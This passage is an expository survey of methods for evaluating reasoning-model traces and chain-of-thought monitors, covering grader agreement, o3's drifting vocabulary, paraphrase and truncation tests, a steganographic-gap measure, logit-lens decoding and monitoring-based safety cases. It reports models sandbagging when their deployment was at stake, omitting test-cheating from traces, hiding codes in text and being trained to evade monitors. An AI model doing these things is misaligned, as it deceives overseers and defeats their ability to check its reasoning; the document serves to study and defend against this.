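Whether a grader should penalise Chinese depends on what it is meant to detect. Emmons and colleagues penalise it deliberately because they want to know about any unexpected change of language. The same penalty is a mistake for someone who wants to know whether the text is gibberish. In *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that language systematically biases AI graders' scores. They warn that this can greatly change how many texts pass a fixed threshold. A figure such as "20%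 of traces scored 7 or more" depends on such a threshold.

### Readable to whom?

An evaluator can test whether a reader can use a trace, instead of asking a grader whether it seems clear. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ran such a test in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, with small AI models as the readers.

The researchers had 12 open models solve competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic questions from law school admissions tests. They used only problems that all the large models had solved. They cut each trace off after three sentences, after six, and so on, and gave each part to a weaker model (Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B), which had to finish the problem. A trace's score, which they call first-order transfer utility, is how often the weaker model got the right answer, averaged over the length of the trace.

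| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
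| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last for helpfulness. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models write the least helpful traces, but this is only a loose tendency. Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 were third and fourth for accuracy, and their traces were among the most helpful. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, but the correlation calculated from the 12 overall ranks in the table is only about −0.17.

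The link with length is clearer, since the four models with the longest traces ranked in the top four. To check whether long traces help just because they state the answer early, the researchers also scored the traces using only the text before the answer first appeared, and the ranking stayed much the same.

Emmons and colleagues' grader gave GPT-OSS-120B a slightly higher legibility score than R1, which does not match this ranking. It scored R1 higher for coverage, and flagged that GPT-OSS-120B sometimes left out how it derived its answer. Roytburg and colleagues' definition of "legibility" includes how thoroughly a trace sets out the reasoning, so their test probably measures coverage as much as clarity.

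The choice of weak model made little difference to the ranking. The ranks based on Phi-3-Mini and on Llama-3.2-1B had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. But the two models differed greatly when they had to check a trace instead of finishing it. For this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro put an error into some correct traces and carried it through to a wrong answer. Each model's score was the average of the share of wrong traces it caught and the share of correct traces it passed. On mathematics, Phi-3-Mini scored 86.5%, while Llama-3.2-1B scored 40%, which is worse than guessing. The two models solve about the same share of the problems on their own, roughly a fifth.

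On the science questions, no checker scored above 57%. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that checking a scientific argument requires facts that the trace doesn't supply. A reader who lacks those facts may understand every sentence without being able to tell which are true.

People may differ from small models in what they find helpful. For example, repetition doesn't seem to harm a small model, but it may make a person stop paying attention. Experience also affects how readable a trace seems. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research may have read more raw traces than anyone else, according to a colleague. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen said that after enough reading, traces that would baffle any reasonable newcomer can seem fairly normal. The staff who have to monitor a model may therefore not be able to read traces that a specialist calls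 readable.

### Measuring agreement

Two graders can give similar average scores without marking down the same traces. To find out whether they agree, we have to compare their verdicts trace by trace and allow for the agreement that chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of traces on which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, calculated from how often each reader gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 when the readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

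Suppose two readers sort two sets of 100 traces into readable and unreadable. Each reader calls 90 traces readable in the first set and 50 in the second.

| | Mostly readable set | Evenly split set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say readable | 82 | 42 |
| Both say unreadable | 2 | 42 |
| Only the first reader says readable | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second reader says readable | 8 | 8 |
| Agreement | 84% | 84% |
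| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The readers agreed on 84% of traces in both sets. In the mostly readable set, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. At least one reader objected to 18 traces in that set, but both objected to only two of those. So when bad traces are rare, readers can agree on most traces and still disagree about which ones are bad.

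Roytburg and colleagues measured agreement on *backtracking*, where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. Two people annotated 60 traces between them, and the researchers compared their annotations with an AI judge's. Kappa was 0.71 for whether a trace contained any backtracking, but only 0.23 for the exact number of times it happened. If a model suggests four approaches in a row, it isn't obvious whether to count that as backtracking four times, once or never. Ordinary kappa also gives no credit for near misses, so a count of six against seven lowers it as much as a count of zero against seven. The people and the judge agreed much more closely on which traces had more backtracking than others.

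Readers who often disagree about individual traces can still agree on how models compare. Roytburg and colleagues had three versions of Gemini look for backtracking in the full set of traces, and compared each version's verdicts with the consensus of the other two. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.44 to 0.71. When the graders ranked the 12 models by amount of backtracking, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. Individual mistakes can cancel out over thousands of traces, so it may be safer to trust a grader's comparison of two models than its verdict on a particular trace.

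Mistakes that readers share don't cancel out. Two English speakers who both take "aggregator" to mean software at a water plant would have a kappa of 1 on its meaning, and both could be wrong. Levy and colleagues' participants were usually wrong about which sentence had prompted another, even when at least half of them chose the same one. AI graders with similar training may share mistakes too. Two of the three Gemini judges were versions of Gemini 2.5, and they agreed better with each other than with the third, newer judge. Emmons and colleagues compared those same two versions, so the graders' similar averages are weaker support than similar averages from unrelated graders would be.

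### What does the text say?

Informed readers have interpreted the word "Redwood" in GPT-5's traces differently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in an evaluation but wrongly thought that another organisation, such as Redwood Research, was running it. In their post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote this and suggest that the model may not have been mistaken, because they think it uses "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

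Suppose a model writes in its trace, "This looks like a Redwood test." In METR's interpretation, the model has a false belief about who is testing it, while in the other interpretation it has correctly recognised a safety test. An evaluator who counts how often models understand their situation would count this sentence as understanding only under the second interpretation.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's evidence comes from the five scenarios they used to study o3's vocabulary. In these, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. This supports their interpretation but doesn't prove it. Redwood Research works on those subjects, so a model that believed the organisation ran most such tests would also use its name often and in the same contexts. METR was also writing about a different model.

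At least one trace seems to be about the organisation. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese retelling of the podcast interview, the model guessed that Redwood Research had designed the scenario to collect examples of deception and train a detector on them. Both interpretations may be right in different places, much as British people use "hoover" for one company's products and for any vacuum cleaner. To check, someone would have to look for uses where only one meaning makes sense.

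Other words in o3's traces are even harder to interpret. Schoen informally estimated on The Cognitive Revolution that o3's uses of words such as "vantage" and "illusions" make a lot of sense about a third of the time and don't seem to make much sense otherwise. The uses that make sense tend to be closest to ordinary English, as when the model writes of giving the illusion of passing a test. Schoen points out that readers are biased here, because they recognise a meaning most easily when it resembles one they already know. The true share could be higher if the model uses the words in ways that no reader has worked out, or lower because a use can seem to make sense and still be misleading, as "watchers" shows.

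The researchers first hoped to make a dictionary that translated each odd word into English, but they found that the meanings depended too much on context. As far as Schoen can tell, "illusions" never means something completely unrelated, such as a truck, but it doesn't always mean that the model is hiding something.

A reader also needs to see the prompt. One odd phrase in these tests, "layer deployment", was Schoen's own typo in the instructions. Someone who saw only a trace that repeated it might have thought the model had invented it.

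### What does the text show about the model?

The third kind of disagreement is the hardest to resolve, because readers may accept the same description of the text and still disagree. In 2026, 1a3orn, nostalgebraist and Schoen, who had read different things, argued online about what o3's strange wording shows about reasoning models in general.

| | Had read | Concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1a3orn | Hundreds of traces from models with public weights, and published excerpts from o3 | Most odd wording copies human shorthand, and o3's repetitive strings are a flaw that better training would remove |
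| nostalgebraist | Traces from many companies' models, and published examples from o3 | o3 is unusually hard to read, and other models, some of them more capable, write something close to ordinary English |
| Schoen | Raw traces from o3 at several stages of training | Words drift from their usual meanings by default, and a very tidy trace suggests that a company put pressure on it |

Some of the argument was about what was being claimed. 1a3orn wouldn't be surprised if models gave terms like "watchers" slightly more formal meanings, but said that bored nine-year-olds could invent more of a language in five minutes. Schoen replied that the claim was that familiar words change their meanings, not that models invent a language from nothing. Schoen had at first argued against the view that models write clear English by default, but neither 1a3orn nor nostalgebraist claimed that they do.

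Each side then asked what would change the other's mind. Schoen asked 1a3orn what they would expect to see if they were wrong. 1a3orn had already conceded that o3's odd words were common, and wanted evidence that came from neither o3 nor Jozdien's study. 1a3orn thought GPT-5 had probably learned its similar words from o3, and so didn't count them as new evidence. That standard is reasonable, and a strange vocabulary that arose independently in another company's models would meet it.

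nostalgebraist asked Schoen which observations his view ruled out, if undisclosed training could explain away every clear trace, and gave R1 as an example. Schoen had cited R1's illegible traces as support, but when nostalgebraist said that R1 was usually legible, Schoen answered that DeepSeek had trained it to be.

Schoen thought this misrepresented the argument, because his view predicted strange traces in R1-Zero, which had not had that training, and fewer in R1. nostalgebraist pointed out that Jozdien's study found little difference, with average illegibility scores of 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1. The comparison no longer helps either side much, because the R1 score probably came from a faulty copy of the model.

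An invented example shows how much of nostalgebraist's objection holds. Suppose companies nearly always put pressure on their models' traces, so that only 12% of models would write strangely even if drift is the default, and 1% would if it isn't. Finding one strange model then multiplies the odds in favour of Schoen's view by 12, while finding one clear model multiplies them by 0.88/0.99, or about 0.89. Someone can therefore consistently treat strange traces as strong evidence and clear ones as weak evidence. But clear traces must still count for something, because nine independent clear models would cut the odds by about two thirds.

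The result depends on how often companies put training pressure on traces, which outsiders rarely know. Schoen said that models such as Gemini and Grok should not count as evidence for either side unless somebody knows how their developers trained them. If companies published that information, each clear trace would be stronger evidence for one side or the other.

The exchange ended without agreement. Schoen felt the others kept merging separate claims into a caricature, and nostalgebraist agreed that continuing was no longer worth the effort. But the exchange did lead nostalgebraist to rerun the R1 test. Jozdien accepted the rerun but thought Schoen's claims still held up pretty well without the original result.

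In the podcast, Schoen goes further and says that a clean trace worries him more than a garbled one, because a garbled trace suggests that nobody trained the model to make its reasoning look good. He cites AISI's tests of cheating on cybersecurity tasks, in which Anthropic's Fable was less likely than any other model to mention the cheating in its trace. People usually assume that clear reasoning makes a model easier to trust. Both views can be right, since a clear trace is easier to check but may also come from training that taught the model what to leave out.

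The same difficulty arises with a single model's motives. In work with OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues studied *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Schoen recalled that in 50 or 60% of cases, the trace contained five or more reasons for sandbagging, such as that the instructions were confusing or that the user wanted a low score. Readers who thought the model was confused and readers who thought it was protecting itself could each find a sentence to support their view. Checking for such alternative explanations was probably the most time-consuming part of the project. Changing the stated consequences of a high score helped to distinguish between them. The model sandbagged only when its own deployment or capabilities were at stake.

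## Which tests can find what reading misses?

When readers can't tell what a trace means, evaluators can experiment on it. They can reword it, cut it short, insert a mistake, give it to another model, or examine the model's internal activity. Most of these tests check whether a model's behavior changes. They can reveal hidden messages that readers miss, because a message that helps a model affects its performance.

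### Rewording the trace

In a *paraphrase test*, an evaluator rewords a model's reasoning trace and checks whether the model does worse with the new version. If the model stores information in the choice between "minus" and "take away", rewording should scramble that information and leave the arithmetic intact. A drop in performance suggests that the model was relying on the original phrasing. The test might also expose semantic drift, for example if a paraphraser changed "aggregator" to "data-collection software" and the model lost the meaning it had attached to the original word.

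In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a chat model with 175 billion parameters relied on the particular wording of its reasoning. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from school science to logic. They reworded the beginning of each trace, then had the model write the rest and answer. The model did about as well as with its own wording, so they concluded that the traces' usefulness didn't depend on their particular phrasing. But these traces averaged only four sentences, which leaves little room for a code.

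Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025 on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model. Rewording a trace while the model is still writing can distract it. In a trial, just asking Claude to put its thoughts between tags lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%, without any rewording. The main experiment therefore used finished traces:

1. The researchers collected 10,000 of the model's traces on mathematics problems, all with correct answers.
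2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded them.
3. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original traces and another copy on the reworded ones.
4. They tested both copies on competition mathematics.

If the original phrasing had carried a useful code, the copy trained on it should have done better than the copy trained on the reworded text. Their accuracy differed by about 1.4 percentage points. Reasoning in writing, by comparison, improved accuracy by more than 50 points. The experimenter guessed that the rewording had broken at least a fifth of any link between phrasing and later reasoning. If that guess is right, a code could account for at most five times the difference, or about 7 points.

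Anwar and colleagues tested how much hidden information rewording removes. They fine-tuned a model to summarise loan applications and, in a separate run, to accept or reject each application from its summary. The right decision depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The summaries conveyed this through a code without stating it. Someone who used only the financial facts would be right about 70% of the time. The model learned six such codes and was right every time with each.

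Another model then reworded 1,000 summaries for each code. It followed either light instructions adapted from Anthropic's or heavy ones that told it to disrupt every feature of the wording but keep the meaning.

| What carried the signal | Accuracy after light rewording | Accuracy after heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
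| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Complaints about missing information that the form never requested | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable interpretation of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Light rewording completely removed only one code, the choice between active and passive sentences. The guess of one fifth holds for that code and for the choice between "employment" and "job", but not for the other four codes. The complaints and the slanted interpretations survived even heavy rewording, because they were part of the meaning that a paraphraser is supposed to preserve. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) likewise found that messages carried by patterns of high-level reasoning survived ordinary rewording better than those carried by keywords, though a paraphraser given the strategy could remove much of the signal.

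Heavy rewording also changed or lost some facts. An AI judge found errors or losses in 16% of the summaries it compared. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742. Anthropic's paraphraser made mistakes too. In one published example, it changed "Actually, hang on" to "This is wrong", although the calculation was right.

A drop in performance may therefore be due to lost facts, and if performance doesn't drop, the code may have survived. Anthropic's version can also miss a code if the base model doesn't learn it from 10,000 examples, because the original phrasing then gives that model no advantage. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they planted their codes, and that a code that developed during ordinary training might be easier to disrupt. Mathematics also leaves less room for slanting the facts than a loan summary does.

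An evaluator can make the test more informative by first planting a known code and checking that the paraphraser removes it, much as planted examples measure a reader's sensitivity. If paraphrasing real traces then doesn't lower the model's performance, the model probably wasn't relying on that kind of code for those tasks. The result wouldn't rule out a message that had no effect on the answers, or one carried by the meaning of the text, which paraphrasing preserves.

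### Cutting, corrupting and transplanting traces

Lanham and colleagues also cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. In a separate test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The last two columns below show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
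|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer however much of its trace was missing, so the missing text, including anything encoded in it, made little difference to those answers. On the logic questions, cutting the trace often changed the answer, so the model did depend on it there, even though having a trace barely improved accuracy.

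If cutting text changes an answer, that shows the text mattered, but not whether the model was using its apparent meaning. To look for hidden information, an evaluator would have to remove only the parts that seem useless to a reader. The truncation test in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* came close to this, but its cuts also removed any legible reasoning that followed. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* also cast doubt on some of the illegible traces.

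A planted mistake gives better evidence about meaning. In one of the algebra problems, 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is the share of the population with at least four, which is 7.2%. When Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was slightly nearer. The model had clearly used the altered figure in its ordinary sense.

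If the answer doesn't follow the mistake, the model may have ignored the sentence, or noticed the mistake and corrected it. The mistake may also have been a poor one, since another model wrote the mistakes and the researchers judged only that at least 80% of them were plausible. A model that fails without its trace but ignores every visible error in it would be more suspicious, because it would be getting something from the text other than its apparent meaning.

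A reasoning trace could improve a model's answers simply by giving it extra computation. To check, Lanham and colleagues replaced whole traces with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy on any of the eight tasks. Astra does benefit from filler, so evaluators now need to repeat this check for each new model.

Training on damaged text can also hurt a model even if the text had no hidden information. In its 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a smaller model on traces with words removed at random. Removing 5% of the words lowered the model's accuracy slightly, and removing 20% lowered it much more. But the loss was about the same for original and reworded traces, so it was not evidence of a code that depended on the original phrasing.

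Evaluators can also copy a finished trace into a new attempt at the same question. L. Bernick did this with QwQ, sampling several answers for each trace and comparing their accuracy with the model's usual accuracy on that question. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but this pattern did not hold once Bernick controlled for the length of the reasoning. Without that control, a benefit of longer reasoning would have looked like evidence of a private language. Any comparison between strange and ordinary traces could mislead in the same way, because the traces may also differ in question difficulty or in which company hosted the model.

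### Comparing what two models get from the same trace

A different transplant test gives the trace to another model. If the trace helps the model that wrote it but not an equally capable one, the first model may be using information in it that the second can't decode. Anwar and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called the *steganographic gap*.

They start from *usable information*, which is how much a text improves the best score that a given model can achieve on a given task:

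I = U(question and trace) − U(question alone)

Here U is the best average score the model can reach with what it has. A text in French contains no usable information for a model that knows only English, however much it says. The gap is the difference in usable information between the model that wrote the trace and a trusted comparison model that doesn't know any code:

Δ = I(writer) − I(comparison)

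Suppose two models have to say whether a lamp is on or off, and each must answer at once, without further reasoning.

| | Correct without the trace | Correct with the trace | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the trace | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Comparison model | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 40 − 10 = 30 points. Dividing it by the writer's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so the comparison model could not use three quarters of what the writer got from the trace. If the trace had been in plain English, both models should have reached 90%, and the gap would have been zero.

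The evaluator doesn't need to know what ordinary text looks like. Not knowing this was the main obstacle to applying Cachin's definition to traces. Even a statistically undetectable message could produce a gap if it helped the model on the task.

#### How well the measure works

Anwar and colleagues tested the gap on codes they had created. In one experiment, they trained three models to track whether a coin showed heads or tails. The first reasoned normally, the second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

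| Model that wrote the trace | Comparison model | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 0.92 |
| Two code words | No code words | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |

When the same model played both roles, the gap was about zero. In both of the lower rows, two words were unfamiliar to the comparison model, but the gaps were very different. Counting unfamiliar words therefore can't show how well the comparison model can use a trace, so this has to be measured.

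The researchers also showed a comparison model traces with varying shares of their words in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. As expected, the gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. In the loan experiment, the gap was at least 27 percentage points for all six codes, including the two that survived heavy rewording.

A gap can appear even when nothing is hidden, if the comparison model is bad at using the text. For the code in the headings, the comparison model was right only 48% of the time, although the summaries gave it the financial facts. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, close to the 70% achievable from those facts. Much of the gap had come from the unfamiliar format. A comparison model that starts out weaker may also gain more from a clear trace than the writer does, which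 makes the gap negative and could cancel out the effect of a real code.

Evaluators also have to choose the right task. ROT-13 doesn't change digits, so a comparison model could still use the numbers in a ciphered mathematics trace to predict the answer, and the gap stayed near zero. When the task was to tell whether the trace mentioned being in an evaluation, the gap for the same kind of text rose sharply, so an evaluator who tested only answer prediction would have missed this gap.

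A human reader could miss a message even when the gap is zero. In another version of the loan experiment, a model learned through reinforcement learning to signal the decision through the tone of its summaries. An untrained model could use the tone just as well, reaching about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues reasonably say that this code is public and therefore not steganographic by their definition. But a person who took a gloomy summary at face value could miss that its tone conveyed the applicant's nationality.

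A company may have no trusted model of equal ability to compare with its most capable one. An older version might share some of its habits of reading and writing, and so be able to decode the hidden information the evaluator is looking for. The researchers saw a possible sign of this when they trained a version of GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher and found that other GPT-4.1 models could use its traces better than GPT-5 models could. A model that knows about the test could also deliberately do badly when given its own trace, which would close the gap.

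### Reading the model's internal activity

The tests so far use only the model's input and output text. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes in each layer as it writes. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested whether these numbers could reveal reasoning that the model had written in cipher.

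Researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 85,500 examples in which the trace was in ROT-13 and the answer in English. They then asked it 50 questions that each required two intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. For that question, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California, which it would write as "Pnyvsbeavn".

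They decoded the trace with the *logit lens*. A language model normally converts the activity of its last layer into a choice of token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows the token the model would be most likely to output if it stopped there. While the model was spelling out a word in cipher, applying the lens to its later middle layers often produced the English word. The match was best around layer 58.

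Fang and Marks collected these English words for the whole trace, and a small model turned them into readable paragraphs. A larger model then compared the paragraphs with the true English version. The paragraphs from layer 58 scored much better than those from layer 40, and improved further when the researchers kept only the words the lens rated highly.

The decoding is called unsupervised because the program isn't given the cipher or any translated examples. But Fang and Marks knew the cipher, and used the true translations to find that layer 58 worked best. Someone facing an unknown code would have to try different layers and judge the results by whether they made sense, which could favour a fluent but wrong translation.

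The cipher was also an easy case, since every word has an exact English equivalent. Fang and Marks warn that their light fine-tuning may have left the model's English reasoning mostly unchanged in the middle layers and added a step near the end that converts it to cipher. A code that developed through reinforcement learning might not correspond to English in this way. In steganographic reasoning, the same layers would also have to produce a sensible cover text, so the lens might show only the cover text.

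A plan that appears in decoded activity but not in the trace is a strong reason to investigate, though the decoder could have made it up. Finding nothing rules out only what the tool would have detected, and researchers can estimate what that is only for models whose secrets they already know. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that tools for translating internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company uses in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

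### Can a monitor tell what the model did?

An evaluator who wants to know whether monitoring works can also skip the question of how information might be hidden, and test whether a monitor can infer facts about the model's conduct that the evaluator already knows. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of this kind in 2025, covering 24 test environments. They use three ways of establishing the facts:

- In *intervention* evaluations, the researchers change something, such as adding a hint to the question. If the model's answers change, the monitor should find evidence of the hint in the trace.
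- In *process* evaluations, human experts list the few ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- In *outcome-property* evaluations, the researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

An intervention can expose information that reading misses. Suppose a model chooses option C on 20% of questions without a hint, and on 80% with a hint that points to C. The hint caused at least 60 of those 80 percentage points, or three quarters of the C answers. If a monitor finds signs of the hint in only 30% of the C answers, it must have missed at least 60% of the answers that the hint changed.

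Monitors also have to avoid false alarms. OpenAI's score multiplies the share of real cases a monitor flags by the share of ordinary cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of ordinary ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect when a model tells users what they want to hear. Those scores improved when researchers asked the model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new reasoning traces. Giving the monitor only the new answers helped less, so the traces apparently contained more relevant information than the answers did. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

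A low score could mean that the model left the relevant fact out of its trace, disguised it, or stated it in a way that the monitor overlooked. An evaluator could use the steganographic gap to look for a disguise, or a better monitor to look for an oversight. A high score is good evidence that the monitor can detect the tested influence in those circumstances, but little evidence that it can detect the influence of other facts. OpenAI warns that the results may not carry over to real use, especially as models get better at recognising tests.

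If models misbehave less often, the monitor has fewer real cases to detect, so its score on tests of misconduct becomes less certain. Evaluators can still test the monitor on harmless facts, such as which theorem a model used, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well such results predict failures that matter.

### Combining the tests in a safety argument

None of these tests can show that a trace hides nothing. In 2025, Julian Schulz proposed an argument that doesn't need to. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* applies it to one dangerous action at a time, such as a model copying itself off its company's servers. It has two premises:

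- *Inability*: the model can't carry out the action unless it uses its trace to keep track of the steps.
- *Detection*: a monitor would catch the reasoning that the model would have to write.

If both are true, the model can't carry out the action without the monitor catching it. The trace doesn't have to be faithful in general. It could contain irrelevant remarks or a false account of how the model solved a harmless problem, as long as the model can't do the reasoning that the dangerous action requires unnoticed.

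If a model fails all 200 independent attempts at a dangerous task without writing out its reasoning, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate under that condition is about 1.5%. If the monitor also misses no more than 5% of traces containing the reasoning the model needs, the chance that an attempt succeeds unnoticed is at most about 6.5%, the sum of the two limits. This holds only if the model really tried in the tests, and if its reasoning in use is no better disguised than the reasoning the monitor was tested on.

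Switching off a model's reasoning trace isn't enough to test whether it can solve a problem without one. The model can work through the problem in its answer instead, which would make it look more capable without a trace than it is. If the trace isn't replaced with filler text, the test may also miss computation that the model could do while writing a harmless-looking trace.

To test a monitor, evaluators have to help the model evade it. Schulz describes experiments in which Scott Emmons and colleagues gave models more and more help. They explained the monitoring, suggested ways to hide reasoning, provided private space for planning, and used an automated search for better strategies. Finally, they trained the model against the monitor, and with enough training the model escaped detection completely.

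Since enough training can defeat a monitor, evaluators need to know whether the model's real training put comparable pressure on its traces. Schulz considers this an open problem. For a model in wide use, Schulz argues that evaluators should give the model every kind of help that could fit in a prompt, because it will probably come across published descriptions of how to hide reasoning.

Each of the tests can support one or both of the premises.

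| Test | Premise it supports | Reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting the task without a trace | Inability | The model fails, even with filler |
| Truncation | Inability | The model fails when steps are missing |
| Corruption | Detection | Later steps follow the visible mistake |
| Paraphrase | Detection | Performance holds up after rewording that removes planted codes |
| Transplanting and the steganographic gap | Detection | A well-matched comparison model gains as much from the trace |
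| Decoding internal activity | Both | A tool that finds planted secrets finds no dangerous reasoning missing from the trace |
| Monitorability evaluations | Detection | The monitor infers the known facts, with few false alarms |

Most of the tests try to detect information hidden in the written reasoning. But Astra's gains in unwritten reasoning weaken the case that it can't do a task without writing out its steps, and better monitoring of the text can't make up for that. Developers would have to show that the model can't do longer or harder tasks without written reasoning, or use an argument that doesn't depend on written reasoning at all.

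Both premises also depend on the model doing its best in tests. It could pretend to need its trace or to be unable to disguise its reasoning. Even training a model to evade the monitor may not reveal the ability to disguise reasoning if the model avoids trying the behaviour that training would reward. Schulz suggests testing for the ability through transfer learning, the effect that training on one task has on learning another. This might reveal a skill the model wouldn't demonstrate when asked. Shiromani and co-authors have since taken this approach.
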